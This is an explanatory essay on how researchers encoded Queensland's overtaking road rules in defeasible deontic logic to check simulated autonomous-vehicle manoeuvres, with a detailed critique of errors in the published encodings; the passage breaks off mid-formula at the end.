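# Encoding Queensland's road rules in logic so that autonomous vehicles can be checked for compliance: the work of Guido Governatori, Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues

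## The problem, the researchers and the logic they used

Queensland, in north-eastern Australia, sets out its road rules in a 2009 state regulation. Between 2019 and 2023, a group of computer scientists and road-safety researchers, most of them in Brisbane, translated the rules on overtaking into a formal logic. They wanted a program that could check whether an autonomous vehicle, one driven by software, had kept to those rules. Guido Governatori, who specialises in representing law in logic, and Hanif Bhuiyan, who did the work as a doctoral project, co-wrote every paper.

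Makers of autonomous vehicles have reason to want such a program because United Nations regulations require developers to show that their vehicles comply with local traffic rules. Lukas Westhofen and co-workers at the German Aerospace Center point out this requirement in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*. Proofs and monitoring tools can supply the evidence only after someone has put the rules into a form that a machine can interpret.

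### Why rules written for people are hard for software

Some road rules can be put into software with little change. To check a speed limit, for example, a program compares the vehicle's speed with the limit. Rule 140 of the Queensland rules is harder to encode because it says a driver must not overtake unless the driver has "a clear view of any approaching traffic" and can "safely overtake" the vehicle in front. People decide whether both conditions are met by looking and judging. A vehicle's sensors supply positions, speeds and lane numbers, none of which directly measures whether the view is clear. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023) observe in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* that even a rule as plain as "overtake when safe" requires awareness of the surroundings and sometimes a value judgement.

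The group divides the problem into open texture, exceptions and conflicts. Open texture is wording that doesn't settle in advance which cases it covers. Rule 140, for example, doesn't say how far ahead a driver must be able to see to have a "clear view", and in Australia only the courts can give an authoritative answer. A program, however, must return a yes or a no at every moment. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues also count "approaching traffic" as vague in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules* (2022). A car two kilometres away in the oncoming lane is approaching, but few drivers would wait for it to pass before overtaking.

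Rule 141 forbids a driver, "except the rider of a bicycle", to overtake to the left of another vehicle. It lists further exceptions after the word "unless", including one for multi-lane roads and one for overtaking a vehicle that is signalling and turning right. A program that encoded only the ban would classify much lawful driving as illegal.

A conflict arises when two provisions apply to the same act and lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a driver passes a parked car on its left. The ban in Rule 141 applies, and so does its exception for a vehicle that "is stationary and can be safely overtaken". A human reader sees at once that the exception overrides the ban, but a program that stores the two as separate statements will derive that the manoeuvre is both forbidden and allowed. As the group uses the term, an exception becomes a conflict when the formal language has no way to handle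 it. The same remedy can therefore work for exceptions and conflicts, while open texture needs a different one.

### Australian law in late 2026

The rules also depend on there being a driver, which Queensland legislation defines as a "person", and a driving system cannot legally be one. Charles Darwin University's *But officer, I wasn't driving!* describes this difficulty in its summary of a study of police stopping powers. The group's encodings bypass the problem by putting the autonomous vehicle in the driver's place.

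Current Australian laws do not allow the use of automated vehicles on public roads, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles* page, although the states permit controlled trials. The department is developing an Automated Vehicle Safety Law, which would make a certified corporation responsible for the safety of a driving system and set up a regulator to oversee it. In November 2025 the Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting (2025) agreed to conditional deployment in selected locations from 2027, with the rest of the country to follow as each jurisdiction becomes ready. The new law may come later than 2027. Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) reported in October that a Tesla submission to a parliamentary inquiry gives 2029 as the expected date.

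The National Transport Commission maintains the Australian Road Rules, the model text that the states have largely copied into their own law. The drafters assumed that a human would control the vehicle, and the commission is now updating the rules for vehicles that drive themselves. Any encoding of Queensland's current wording may therefore need to be redone.

### The researchers, their papers and the rules they covered

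Bhuiyan, who wrote the software, held a doctoral scholarship at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, and also belonged to CARRS-Q, the road-safety research centre of Queensland University of Technology. In CSIRO's *FEBRUARY* profile, Bhuiyan expressed hope that the system would help developers of the vehicles, as well as transport authorities that want to know whether a given rule has an adequate interpretation. Governatori supervised the work with Andry Rakotonirainy and Andy Bond, both of CARRS-Q. He was at Data61 when the project began and had moved to Singapore Management University by the end of 2022. Francesco Olivieri and M. B. Islam were co-authors at the start, and Meng Weng Wong and Avishkar Mahajan, of the Singapore university's Centre for Computational Law, joined in 2022.

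The first paper in the series, *A methodology for encoding regulatory rules* (Bhuiyan, Olivieri and colleagues, 2020), set out a way of turning rules into logic, with overtaking as the example. The group presented it at a workshop in Madrid in December 2019. In 2020, a paper at JURIX, a yearly conference on law and information systems, applied the logic to assessing driving behaviour. Three workshop papers followed in 2022. One was the September paper on validating overtaking. Another, *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle*, appeared in December in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, and has the fullest account of the logic for beginners. The group developed the third, *Driving-decision making of autonomous vehicle according to Queensland overtaking traffic rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2022), into the journal article of September 2023. The journal *Artificial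 Intelligence and Law* published the main account of the checking program online in January 2023 and in print in 2024.

The papers' titles move from encoding rules to checking behaviour and then to making driving decisions, but the methods stay much the same. Even the system in the September 2023 article works on data from a driving simulator, not in real time, and does not steer a car. "Decision making" there means working out what the law permits at a given moment of a manoeuvre.

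Other researchers had formalised traffic rules before. Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff put part of the Vienna traffic rules into higher-order logic to establish who is liable for a collision, and later work by Rizaldi and others addressed the vagueness of "safe distance". Andrea Censi and co-workers built "rulebooks", which arrange rules in a hierarchy, and tried them on three traffic scenarios with 15 rules. Bhuiyan and colleagues argue in the September 2022 paper that none of the earlier projects dealt with vagueness and exceptions together. Since a treatment of one vague term and a ranking of rules already existed, the group's contribution was to handle both problems together and to compare the program's verdicts with those of human drivers.

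The scope is narrow. The September 2022 paper lists seven provisions on overtaking, Rules 140 to 145 including 144A. They cover overtaking in general, overtaking to the left or right of a vehicle, passing a vehicle that displays a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign, the distance to keep from other vehicles and from bicycles, and the duty of a driver who is being overtaken not to speed up. Lane filtering and edge filtering by motorbikes are included because Rule 141 refers to them. A few provisions from elsewhere, such as the one that counts a bicycle as a vehicle, only illustrate the method. In the September 2023 article, Bhuiyan and colleagues list lane changes in their own right, roundabouts and intersection crossings as future work.

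The group chose overtaking because it has many and varied conditions, because it is a significant cause of crashes, and because an autonomous vehicle that could not overtake would often be unable to hold the speed the road requires. Overtaking is a demanding test of how the method handles exceptions, but it gives little evidence of how the method would handle problems such as the order in which four vehicles may leave a junction.

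### Defeasible deontic logic

Classical logic handles exceptions badly. If "overtaking on the left is forbidden" and "overtaking a stationary vehicle on the left is allowed" are both encoded as plain truths, a stationary vehicle produces a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. A coder can avoid this by writing every exception into the ban as a further condition, but must then rewrite the ban whenever the law is amended, and the formula soon stops resembling the legal text. Defeasible logic keeps the ban and the exception as separate rules and records which one takes priority. Defeasible deontic logic adds operators for obligation, prohibition and permission ("deontic" means "concerning duty").

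The raw material is a stock of atoms. An atom is a basic statement, taken from a rule's wording, that is either true or false at a given moment, such as "the driver can safely overtake the vehicle". The December 2022 paper in Borges and colleagues builds a theory out of atoms and their negations with the following parts:

- *Facts* are statements that the reasoner takes as settled, for example that this vehicle is a motorbike.
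- *Strict rules*, written with →, admit no exception. If the premises are beyond dispute, so is the conclusion: a motorbike is a vehicle.
- *Defeasible rules*, written with ⇒, give a conclusion that contrary evidence can overturn.
- *Defeaters*, written with ⇝, can block a conclusion but can never establish one.
- The *superiority relation*, written with >, states which of two conflicting rules wins.

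To draw a conclusion defeasibly, the reasoner needs a rule for that conclusion whose premises all hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either have a premise that does not hold or be outranked by a rule for the original conclusion whose premises all hold. Logicians call such a logic sceptical, because when two equally ranked rules conflict, it draws neither conclusion. They also call it non-monotonic, because a new fact can remove a conclusion that the old facts supported, which cannot happen in classical logic.

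The paper's own toy example concerns edge filtering, which is riding a motorbike along the edge of the road past slower traffic. Simplified a little, with ¬ for "not", the rules are these:

```
s1:  Motorbike      →  Vehicle
r1:  Motorbike      ⇒  EdgeFilter
r2:  Vehicle        ⇒  ¬EdgeFilter
d1:  ¬OTypeLicence  ⇝  ¬EdgeFilter
```

Here EdgeFilter stands for "may edge-filter". A car satisfies only the premise of r2, so it may not edge-filter. For a motorbike whose rider holds the O type (open) licence, r1 and r2 both apply, because rule s1 makes the motorbike a vehicle. Their conclusions conflict, and without a ranking between the two rules, neither conclusion follows.

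Adding r1 > r2 makes the motorbike rule defeat the general rule, so the motorbike may filter. (The paper says here that the vehicle "cannot" edge-filter, which must be a slip, since it ranks the motorbike rule higher.) The ranking does not affect the car, because r1 never applies to it.

The defeater d1 applies when the rider lacks the licence. It opposes r1, and r1 is not ranked above it, so it no longer follows that the motorbike may filter. It doesn't follow that the motorbike may *not* filter either, because a defeater cannot establish that, and r2, which could, still loses to r1. A coder who wants an outright ban for unlicensed riders has to write it as a defeasible rule and rank it above r1. Choices of this kind are easy to get wrong, and the reasoning program will not detect the mistake, since it applies whatever rules and rankings the coder has supplied.

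So far "may" has been part of an atom's meaning, but the deontic operators express it separately. If *A* is the statement that the driver overtakes on the left, then [O] *A* means that the driver must do so, [F] *A* that the driver is forbidden to, and [P] *A* that the driver has permission. *A* alone describes only what happens on the road. *A* and [F] *A* can both be true, and a checker has to look for this combination because it means the driver is breaking the rule.

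Three equivalences tie the operators together:

```
[F] A  ≡  [O] ¬A
[O] A  ≡  [F] ¬A
[P] A  ≡  ¬[O] ¬A
```

A prohibition is an obligation to refrain, and an obligation is a prohibition on refraining. The third line makes an act permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it, which by the first line means that it is not prohibited. In the motorbike example, r1 would conclude [P] and r2 would conclude [F]. These conclusions still contradict each other, so the ranking is still needed to choose between them. In words, the paper defines a permitted act slightly differently, as one that is neither prohibited nor obligatory. Under the equivalences, an obligatory act can also be permitted. The discrepancy doesn't affect this example because none of the seven rules obliges anyone to overtake, but it would matter in a part of the road code with more positive duties.

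The full logic also has an operator for compensatory obligations, which take effect when someone breaches the original obligation. The encodings of Rules 140 and 141 do not use it.

Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions and conflicts, but it does not resolve open texture, the vagueness of terms such as "safe" and "clear". Whether "the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic" is true must be settled before the logic is applied. In the September 2022 paper, Bhuiyan and colleagues say the logic handles vagueness as well as exceptions, but in the system they describe, a separate step resolves vague terms by deciding from the driving data which atoms are true. People have to choose the numbers that define "safe" and "clear" in that step.

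## How the overtaking rules were translated into logic

The group translated the rules by hand in four steps. The coder defines the atoms, identifies what kind of norm each provision is, sets out its if-then structure, and writes the result in defeasible deontic logic. The method dates from the 2019 workshop paper, and Bhuiyan and colleagues were still using it in September 2023. The coder has to make choices at each step, and some of these choices change which manoeuvres the program classifies as legal.

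### Atoms and types of norm

From a study of the overtaking rules, the group arrived at five sentence patterns for atoms. Bhuiyan and colleagues illustrate them in the September 2022 paper with wording from several parts of the road rules:

| Pattern | Wording | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, predicate, object | driver must not overtake a vehicle | `driver_Overtake_vehicle` |
| Subject, predicate, qualifier, object | the driver can safely overtake the vehicle | `driver_CanSafelyOvertake_vehicle` |
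| Subject, property | a vehicle includes a bicycle | `vehicle_Isabicycle` |
| Subject, predicate, object, object | motorbike between two adjacent lines | `motorbike_InBetween_adjacentLine1_adjacentLine2` |
| Subject, qualifier, predicate, object | a police vehicle is allowed not to display the light | `police_vehicle_allowed_NotToDisplayTheLight` |

The first atom omits "must not" because a deontic operator will express those words later. The police example departs from this practice by keeping "allowed" in its atom. The word does not encode a permission there, because the reasoning program treats an atom's name only as a label. For the same reason, the coder has to write a rule to connect related atoms, such as `driver_CanSafelyOvertake_vehicle` and `driver_Overtake_vehicle`.

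In the second step, the coder sorts provisions into prescriptive norms, which oblige, prohibit or permit, and constitutive norms, which define terms. Words such as "must" and "must not" signal a prescriptive norm, while "is" and "means" signal a constitutive one. Rule 144A contains both, since it requires a driver to pass a bicycle at "a sufficient distance" and defines that distance as at least 1 metre where the speed limit is 60 km/h or less and at least 1.5 metres where the limit is higher. Most of the vague terms in the overtaking rules have no such definition.

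### If-then structure

The third step can take more logical work than is obvious from a rule's wording. Rule 145 forbids a driver who is being overtaken to speed up *until* the other driver has passed, has returned to the lane and is far enough ahead. The ban applies while any of these three conditions is unmet, so the coder needs a separate rule for each. One forbids speeding up while the other driver has not passed, another while the other driver has not returned to the lane, and a third while the other driver is not far enough ahead. The September 2022 paper prints the first of these rules. It also lists Rule 145 among the rules an autonomous vehicle must follow when it overtakes on the right, although the duty applies to the driver being overtaken.

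A coder can also attach a condition to the wrong part of a rule. Rule 143 bans passing on the left of any vehicle, typically a long one, that displays a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign. It has two lists of exceptions, one for when the vehicle is turning left and signalling, and one for all other cases. In the September 2023 article, Bhuiyan and colleagues illustrate the if-then step with this rule and make "turning left" and "signalling left" conditions of the ban itself. In the regulation, those conditions only determine which list of exceptions applies. Taken alone, the illustrated rule would not ban passing on the left of a vehicle that displays the sign but is going straight ahead.

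### Rule 140 worked through

Rule 140, which forbids overtaking without a clear view and the ability to overtake safely, becomes two rules and a ranking. With the atom names shortened, the encoding is:

```
r140:                                   ⇒  [F] Overtake
r140exc:  ClearView & CanOvertakeSafely ⇒  [P] Overtake
r140exc > r140
```

The rule r140 has no premises, so it always applies. If the driver can overtake safely but has no clear view of approaching traffic, one premise of r140exc is missing. Only r140 then applies, and the reasoner concludes [F] *Overtake*. If the driver also has a clear view, both rules apply, but r140exc outranks r140, so the reasoner concludes [P] *Overtake*.

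If the reasoner cannot establish a premise, it treats that premise as not holding. The ban on overtaking therefore applies to a vehicle whose sensors can't confirm a clear view, just as it does to one whose view is blocked. This cautious default comes from the structure of the legal text, which prohibits overtaking unless the driver meets certain conditions.

Negations are easy to get wrong here. In an intermediate version of r140, the December 2022 paper in Borges and colleagues applies the prohibition operator to a negated atom, which forbids the driver *not* to overtake. Under the equivalences between the operators, this means the driver must overtake. The September 2022 paper has the correct form.

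The permission in r140exc also goes slightly beyond the legal text. "Must not overtake unless" lifts one ban when the conditions are met, but it doesn't entitle the driver to overtake if another rule forbids it. This difference matters when several rules apply to one manoeuvre.

### Rule 141 and its exceptions

Rule 141, the ban on overtaking to the left of another vehicle, is a harder test because it has so many exceptions. The December 2022 paper encodes it as one prohibition and seven permissions, shown here with shortened names:

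```
r141:          ⇒ [F] OvertakeLeft
r141_bicycle:  BicycleRider ⇒ [P] OvertakeLeft
r141_a:        MultiLaneRoad & SafeInMarkedLane & MarkedLaneOnLeft
                 ⇒ [P] OvertakeLeft
r141_b_1:      TurningRight & SignallingRight & SafeOnLeft
                 ⇒ [P] OvertakeLeft
r141_b_2:      MakingUTurn & AtCentreOfRoad & SignallingRight & SafeOnLeft
                 ⇒ [P] OvertakeLeft
r141_c:        Stationary & SafeInMarkedLane ⇒ [P] OvertakeLeft
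r141_d_a:      LawfullyLaneFiltering ⇒ [P] OvertakeLeft
r141_d_b:      LawfullyEdgeFiltering ⇒ [P] OvertakeLeft
```

The labels follow the paragraphs of the regulation, so a reader can compare each rule with its source. Paragraph (b) becomes two rules because it covers two manoeuvres by the vehicle in front, a right turn and a U-turn. The coders apply the phrase "from the centre of the road" to U-turns only. That is the natural reading, but another coder could have applied it to right turns too.

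Paragraph (c) does not match its encoding. The Queensland Government's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* (2009) allows a driver to overtake a stationary vehicle on the left if that can be done safely, and it does not mention a marked lane. The encoding reuses the atom from paragraph (a), which concerns safe overtaking *in a marked lane*. If a car has stopped in the middle of a street with no lane markings and there is ample room to its left, the regulation allows a driver to pass on that side. In the encoding, the marked-lane atom is false, so r141_c does not apply and the ban stands.

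The same mistake can also cause the opposite error. Rule r141_c lacks r141_a's premise that the marked lane is on the left. If the only safe marked lane is to the right of the stationary vehicle, both premises of r141_c can still be true, and the reasoner will permit overtaking on the left. The atom for "it is safe to overtake to the left of the vehicle", which the coders already used for paragraph (b), would also have fitted paragraph (c).

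There also appears to be a gap in the rankings. The listing places six of the seven permissions above r141, but it seems to have no such line for r141_d_b, the edge-filtering exception. If the line is missing, a motorcyclist who is lawfully edge filtering sets off both the ban and the permission, neither outranks the other, and the reasoner concludes neither [F] nor [P]. (If another exception also applies, say because the vehicle being passed is stationary, that exception can still defeat the ban.)

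The harm this does depends on how the program treats a missing conclusion. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* (2019), distinguish two kinds of permission. An act is strongly permitted when a norm explicitly allows it, and weakly permitted when the reasoner fails to derive a duty to refrain from it. The edge-filtering rider would have only a weak permission. A program that checks only for prohibitions would pass the rider, while one that requires an explicit [P] would not. Cars are unaffected, since only motorbikes may filter.

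Definitions also cause difficulty. Rule 141(3) excludes trams, buses travelling along tram tracks and vehicles displaying the "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign from the meaning of "vehicle". The printed ban, r141, has no premises, so it lacks this exclusion. The encoding can therefore produce a conflict that the law avoids. When a long truck displays the sign, Rule 143 allows passing it on the left whenever that is safe, but r141 forbids this unless one of its own exceptions applies. Adding constitutive rules of the kind that the second step is meant to identify would fix this. Westhofen and co-workers, writing about German traffic law in Borges and colleagues, describe a similar failure. In their hypothetical example, engineers train a vision system with a definition of "vehicle" that differs from the legal one, and the car then keeps too little distance from rail vehicles.

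The current regulation contains other provisions that the printed encoding lacks. It exempts riders of personal mobility devices, such as e-scooters, along with cyclists. This is easy to add in defeasible logic, since a coder needs only one new permission and one new ranking and can leave the existing rules unchanged. Subsection (1A) is harder to encode because it defines part of the meaning of "safe". It makes overtaking to the left of a stationary vehicle unsafe if the driver is reasonably likely to hit a pedestrian or rider who is on the road or about to enter it. A coder would have to put this test into the stage that settles vague atoms before the reasoner starts, or add a rule that overrides that stage's result.

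### When a general ban meets a specific permission

The exceptions in Rule 141 are easy to find because the word "unless" introduces them. Conflicts between separate rules have no such marker in the wording. Westhofen and co-workers say that two rules conflict if their conditions can hold together but their required outcomes cannot. The coder still has to notice that the outcomes are incompatible, which is difficult when the two rules use different atoms.

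In the September 2022 paper, Bhuiyan and colleagues work through overtaking on the right. Two of the printed rules are, again with shortened names:

```
r140:    ⇒ [F] Overtake
r142_1:  ⇒ [P] OvertakeRight
```

The driver in the example has no clear view, and the paper gives the result as [F] *OvertakeRight*. That is the right legal answer, but the printed rules don't produce it. They yield a ban on overtaking and a permission to overtake on the right. To the reasoner, *Overtake* and *OvertakeRight* are unrelated labels, so it would accept both conclusions without detecting a conflict. The listing is abridged, and the rule that connects the two atoms may be among the omitted lines. A rule and a ranking of this kind would do it:

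```
c1:  [F] Overtake ⇒ [F] OvertakeRight
c1 > r142_1
```

If the view is not clear, r140 bans overtaking in general, c1 extends the ban to overtaking on the right, and c1 defeats r142_1. If the view is clear and overtaking is safe enough, r140exc removes the general ban, so c1 no longer applies and r142_1 permits overtaking on the right. Both results match the paper's.

Logicians call the principle behind c1 deontic closure: if one thing is obligatory and it implies another, the second is obligatory too. Here, a driver who must not overtake must not overtake on the right, because not overtaking at all implies not overtaking on that side. Governatori and Mullins, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, argue that closure should not be a strict law of the logic. They prefer a defeasible rule:

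```
[O] X  and  (X → Y)  ⇒  [O] Y
```

Their example is a ban on camping in public streets combined with a norm that permits camping on Tuesdays. The ban implies a ban on Tuesday camping, but the more specific permission defeats that implied ban. If the Queensland rules followed that pattern, the specific permission to overtake on the right would defeat the carried-over ban, and a driver would be allowed to overtake on the right without being able to see what was coming.

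The cases differ because the lawmaker deliberately made the exception in the camping example, whereas no lawmaker enacted the permission in r142_1. Rule 142 forbids overtaking on the right only when the vehicle in front is signalling right and is either turning that way or starting a U-turn from mid-road. It does not mention other overtaking on the right, and the coders turned that omission into an explicit permission. In Governatori and Mullins's terms, they recorded a weak permission as a strong one, which then needs a special ranking to stop it defeating Rule 140.

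The permissions under Rule 141 need the same treatment. A driver who passes a stationary car on its left is exempt from the ban in Rule 141 but must still comply with Rule 140, because the two rules impose separate duties, each with its own maximum penalty. A carried-over ban on overtaking to the left would therefore have to outrank all seven permissions. A coder could avoid these extra rankings by writing the exceptions as defeaters, which would lift the ban in Rule 141 without granting permission. The program would then have to treat an action as legal whenever no prohibition applies.

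Permissions, by contrast, should not carry over from the general act to the specific one. A driver who meets the conditions of Rule 140 is permitted to overtake, but Rule 141 may still forbid overtaking on the left. The coders therefore had good reason to use separate atoms for overtaking and overtaking on the left, since both conclusions can then hold.

### Whether another coder would write the same rules

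Because of these choices, two people could encode the same rule differently. The group designed the five atom patterns partly to reduce such variation. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study of copyright legislation in which Witt and co-workers found that members of a coding team produced very different formal versions of the same text. Agreement rose greatly when the coders shared naming conventions and a method. However, the variation was in syntax, and coders who use identical atom names can still rank rules differently or disagree about what a provision means.

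The five patterns do not make the atoms uniform, even within the encoding of Rule 141. That encoding uses one atom for safe overtaking in a marked lane and another for safe overtaking on the left, while Rule 140 has a third for safe overtaking in general. The atom for overtaking on the left has no subject, so it fits none of the patterns. The printed rules do not link the three atoms, so the program could find a manoeuvre safe under one and unsafe under another.

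In a comparison published in Borges and colleagues, Wyner, Nazarenko and Lévy found large differences between two formal versions of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. One version, DAPRECO, contains 76 rules that grant permissions, while the other, CLAL, has fewer than 20 permissions. This is partly because CLAL's coders often followed the legal wording and recorded a permission as an exception to a prohibition. The same choice arises with "unless" in the Queensland rules. CLAL also treats a paragraph on transferring personal data as a right of the individual, whereas DAPRECO treats it as an obligation.

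This is weak evidence about coders who share a goal, because the two projects had different goals. DAPRECO's creator wanted a program to reason about compliance and covered 50 of the law's 99 articles, while CLAL's creators wanted to help people search the text and covered all of it. The comparison does give an idea of how much work encoding takes. DAPRECO took an expert in its logic four months, whereas CLAL's creators estimated about 50 hours for annotators used to reading legal texts. The Queensland encodings are closer to DAPRECO in purpose, so extending them from seven overtaking provisions to the whole road code would be a substantial job.

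Other notations could make some mistakes harder to make. In the same volume, Ha-Thanh Nguyen and co-workers have lawyers arrange legal conditions as a tree of yes-or-no questions, with the questions that take priority nearer the root. Every path ends in a verdict, so a completed tree for Rule 141 would have to include one for the edge-filtering rider. But the coder would have to order the exceptions even where the law doesn't. Robert Kowalski and co-workers present Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into logic. A lawyer could probably spot the stray marked lane in paragraph (c) more easily in an English sentence than in a string of atoms.

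A language model could draft a translation of the Queensland rules into logic today. This would save labour, but someone would still have to compare the draft with the regulation. Phuong Nguyen and co-workers have worked on training a program to translate the privacy law into logic using the DAPRECO formulae, but a program trained on one project's encodings is likely to learn that project's choices too.

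*Explainability by design* (Buriola, 2025) offers a more direct way to find errors. Its method also turns legal text into defeasible deontic logic, but it includes a set of scenarios for testing whether the encoding is correct. Experiments also measured how much effort people put into encoding various legal texts. For Rule 141, useful scenarios would include the stationary car on a street without lane markings, the stationary car whose only safe marked lane is on the right, and the edge-filtering motorcyclist. A lawyer could write down the expected answer to each before seeing any logic, and a mismatch with the encoding's answer would expose the faulty rule.

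Tests of this kind need no vehicle or simulator, and they can show that an encoding reproduces a particular reading of the law. If lawyers disagree about that reading, the expected answer is an opinion until a court rules on the point. Each scenario must specify whether the driver has a clear view and can overtake safely, because the encoded rules use those facts as inputs.

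## Checking a simulated overtaking manoeuvre

The checking program gets these facts from recordings of simulated drives. Every 0.05 seconds, the Advanced Driving Simulator at CARRS-Q records the autonomous vehicle's speed, acceleration, position, heading and lane number, along with the road markings, the weather and what other vehicles are doing. The records have no entry for "the driver can safely overtake", so the program has to infer which atoms are true.

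### From simulator records to a verdict

The program first sorts the records into two ontologies, which are structured databases of classes (kinds of things), their properties and their relations. One describes the vehicle's behaviour and the other its surroundings. Together they have 63 classes and 96 properties. Both contain a class for time, which lets the program collect everything that was true at a given step.

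For each atom, the coders wrote one or more queries to the ontologies and stated which answers make the atom true. In the September 2022 paper, Bhuiyan and colleagues report 694 queries for the overtaking rules. The query for the atom "the driver is riding a bicycle" retrieves the vehicle's type. The answer is "autonomous vehicle", so the atom is false. Other atoms need several queries, some with subqueries, and calculations on the speeds and positions returned.

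The program then passes the true atoms and the encoded rules to Turnip, the reasoner for defeasible deontic logic, which works out what the rules prohibit, permit or require at that step.

Turnip treats an unconfirmed atom as not holding, which is cautious for Rule 140 but lax where the atom is a condition of a ban. For example, if the queries miss a turning vehicle's right signal, Turnip does not apply Rule 142's ban on overtaking to the right of that vehicle.

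### The manoeuvre that failed at step 118

In the September 2022 paper, Bhuiyan and colleagues use the program to check one simulated manoeuvre, in which an autonomous vehicle overtakes another car on the right in 11.1 seconds. The program checks each of the manoeuvre's 222 time steps against Rules 140, 142, 144 and 145. It finds overtaking permitted at every step except step 118, 5.9 seconds in, where it finds overtaking prohibited. The researchers explain that the autonomous vehicle did not take account of an approaching vehicle, from which it should have kept a safe distance. Because of that one step, the program classifies the whole manoeuvre as illegal.

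This strictness can be defended legally, because Rule 140 makes no allowance for overtaking that is safe most of the time. But the rule bans an act, while the program applies 222 separate tests, and failing any one of them can be enough for a breach. A lapse of a twentieth of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 metres, counts the same as five seconds on the wrong side of the road.

The isolated failure is also a little odd. If the approaching vehicle was oncoming, the gap kept shrinking, so a gap that was too short at step 118 should still have been too short at step 119. The autonomous vehicle may have returned to its lane one step late, or a calculated value may have briefly crossed its threshold. The verdict is the same either way, though a developer would want to know which happened.

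The paper gives two versions of the rule for combining steps. In one, a manoeuvre is legal if no step is prohibited, and in the other, it is legal if every step is permitted. The two versions can give different results when Turnip derives neither a prohibition nor a permission for a step, as seems to happen with the edge-filtering motorcyclist. The choice doesn't affect the 11.1-second case, because Turnip derived a prohibition or a permission at every step.

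### How the queries settle what words mean

The logic does not define "safe". To decide whether a vehicle "can be safely overtaken in a marked lane", the program checks whether the autonomous vehicle is at a safe distance and can safely change lane, using calculation methods that the coders took from earlier traffic research. In the September 2023 article, Bhuiyan and colleagues use a safe distance of 10 metres as an illustration. With that threshold, 9.9 metres makes the atom false and 10.1 metres makes it true. Once the coders have set the threshold, Turnip uses only the atom's truth value and does not have to interpret "safe", which remains vague in the law.

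The coders also decided by hand which atoms need this treatment and which are "black and white", meaning a simple lookup settles them. Their example of the second kind is that the driver is on a multi-lane road. The program counts this as true if the vehicle's lane number is more than 1, so it wrongly treats a car in lane 1 of a three-lane carriageway as not being on a multi-lane road. If the simulator numbers lanes from the left, drivers passing on the left in the leftmost lane lose the multi-lane exception in Rule 141, though they need it most.

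The test for whether a vehicle is "on the centre of the road" uses two queries, one for the number of lanes in the road and one for the vehicle's lane number. The atom is true if both of these conditions hold:

```
lane ≥ floor(total lanes / lane)
lane < total lanes
```

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number. In the article's example, the vehicle is in lane 2 of 3. Three divided by two is 1.5, which rounds down to 1. Two is at least 1 and less than 3, so the vehicle is on the centre of the road. Lane 1 fails the first condition, because 1 is less than 3, and lane 3 fails the second. Other roads give stranger results:

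| Lanes in the road | Lanes that count as the centre |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | 3, 4 and 5 |

On a six-lane road the test accepts lane 5, next to one edge, but rejects lane 2, next to the other. Its result on two-lane roads matters more, because so many roads have one lane in each direction. Suppose a car on such a road is moving off from beside the centre line to make a U-turn, with its right indicator on. An exception in rule 141 lets a driver pass it on the left if that is safe. The program finds that the car is not on the centre of the road, so it does not apply this exception and, unless another applies, treats the pass as illegal.

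Because of the same false atom, Rule 142's ban on overtaking to the right of a vehicle making such a U-turn doesn't apply either. This error is more dangerous, because the program may permit the driver to pass on the side towards which the car is turning, unless the safety test under Rule 140 prevents it.

Although "centre of the road" looks much less vague than "safe", the coder still had to decide whether it means a lane or a position near the dividing line, and whether to count lanes in both directions. These are questions of legal interpretation, but the answers are in a line of arithmetic that a lawyer reviewing the encoded rules would never see.

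### Matching legal and engineering concepts

In the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, Westhofen and co-workers call this the congruence problem. They distinguish a symbol, such as "vehicle", from the concept it expresses and the things that concept covers. Two parties' interpretations are congruent if every symbol they share covers the same things for both. "On the centre of the road" fails this test on a two-lane road, where the query's version covers nothing.

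They criticise traffic-rule formalisation in general and cite the Queensland method only as related work. They argue that a developer has to show that the system's concepts match the lawyers' before anyone can rely on a proof or a monitoring tool. The match can fail at any handover between lawyers, requirements engineers, programmers and testers, so they want a record that links each technical definition to the legal term it represents. The Queensland program would need such a record for 694 queries.

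The German team had a law firm clarify the terms before they wrote any logic. They formalised 111 rules relevant to motorway driving, using more than 600 terms. They assumed a vehicle's sensors could observe about half of the terms, and defined the other half as atoms. Fewer than 60 atoms lacked a complete definition, half of them because the legal concept was vague, and 62% of the formalised rules were complete.

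They often defined a vague term in two ways, giving one version of the rule that detects clear compliance and another that detects clear violation. German law says that the distance to the vehicle in front must "generally" be large enough to stop in if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The compliance version exempts only vehicles in a convoy. The violation version also exempts anything moving at 10 metres per second or less, since drivers bunch up when traffic starts to move. A car that follows too closely at 5 metres per second is therefore neither clearly compliant nor clearly in violation, and a person has to judge the case. The Queensland queries don't allow for such undecided cases, because each atom must be true or false.

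The Queensland group has a partial answer to this kind of criticism. Bhuiyan and colleagues describe the queries as the "additional interpretation" that an autonomous vehicle needs, and argue that formalising the rules reveals which of them require it. That is a fair claim about the coders' work, since nobody can write a query for "clear view" without noticing that the regulation gives no distance. But coders have to notice such problems themselves, and the centre-of-road test suggests that they can miss one when a phrase looks simple. The program does not flag poor queries, because they return only true or false, as well-judged ones do.

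### Putting distance and time into the logic

Other researchers define distance inside the logic. In 2017, Rizaldi and co-workers wrote traffic rules in a temporal logic, which can state that something always holds or holds until something else happens. They then defined terms such as "safe distance" mathematically. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify their rule checker, so that a programming mistake could not make it miss a violation.

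A simple version of such a definition shows where interpretation comes in. Let the following car travel at speed *v* and brake at rate *a*, let the car in front travel at speed *u* and brake at rate *b*, and let *t* be the following driver's reaction time. The following car can stop in time if

```
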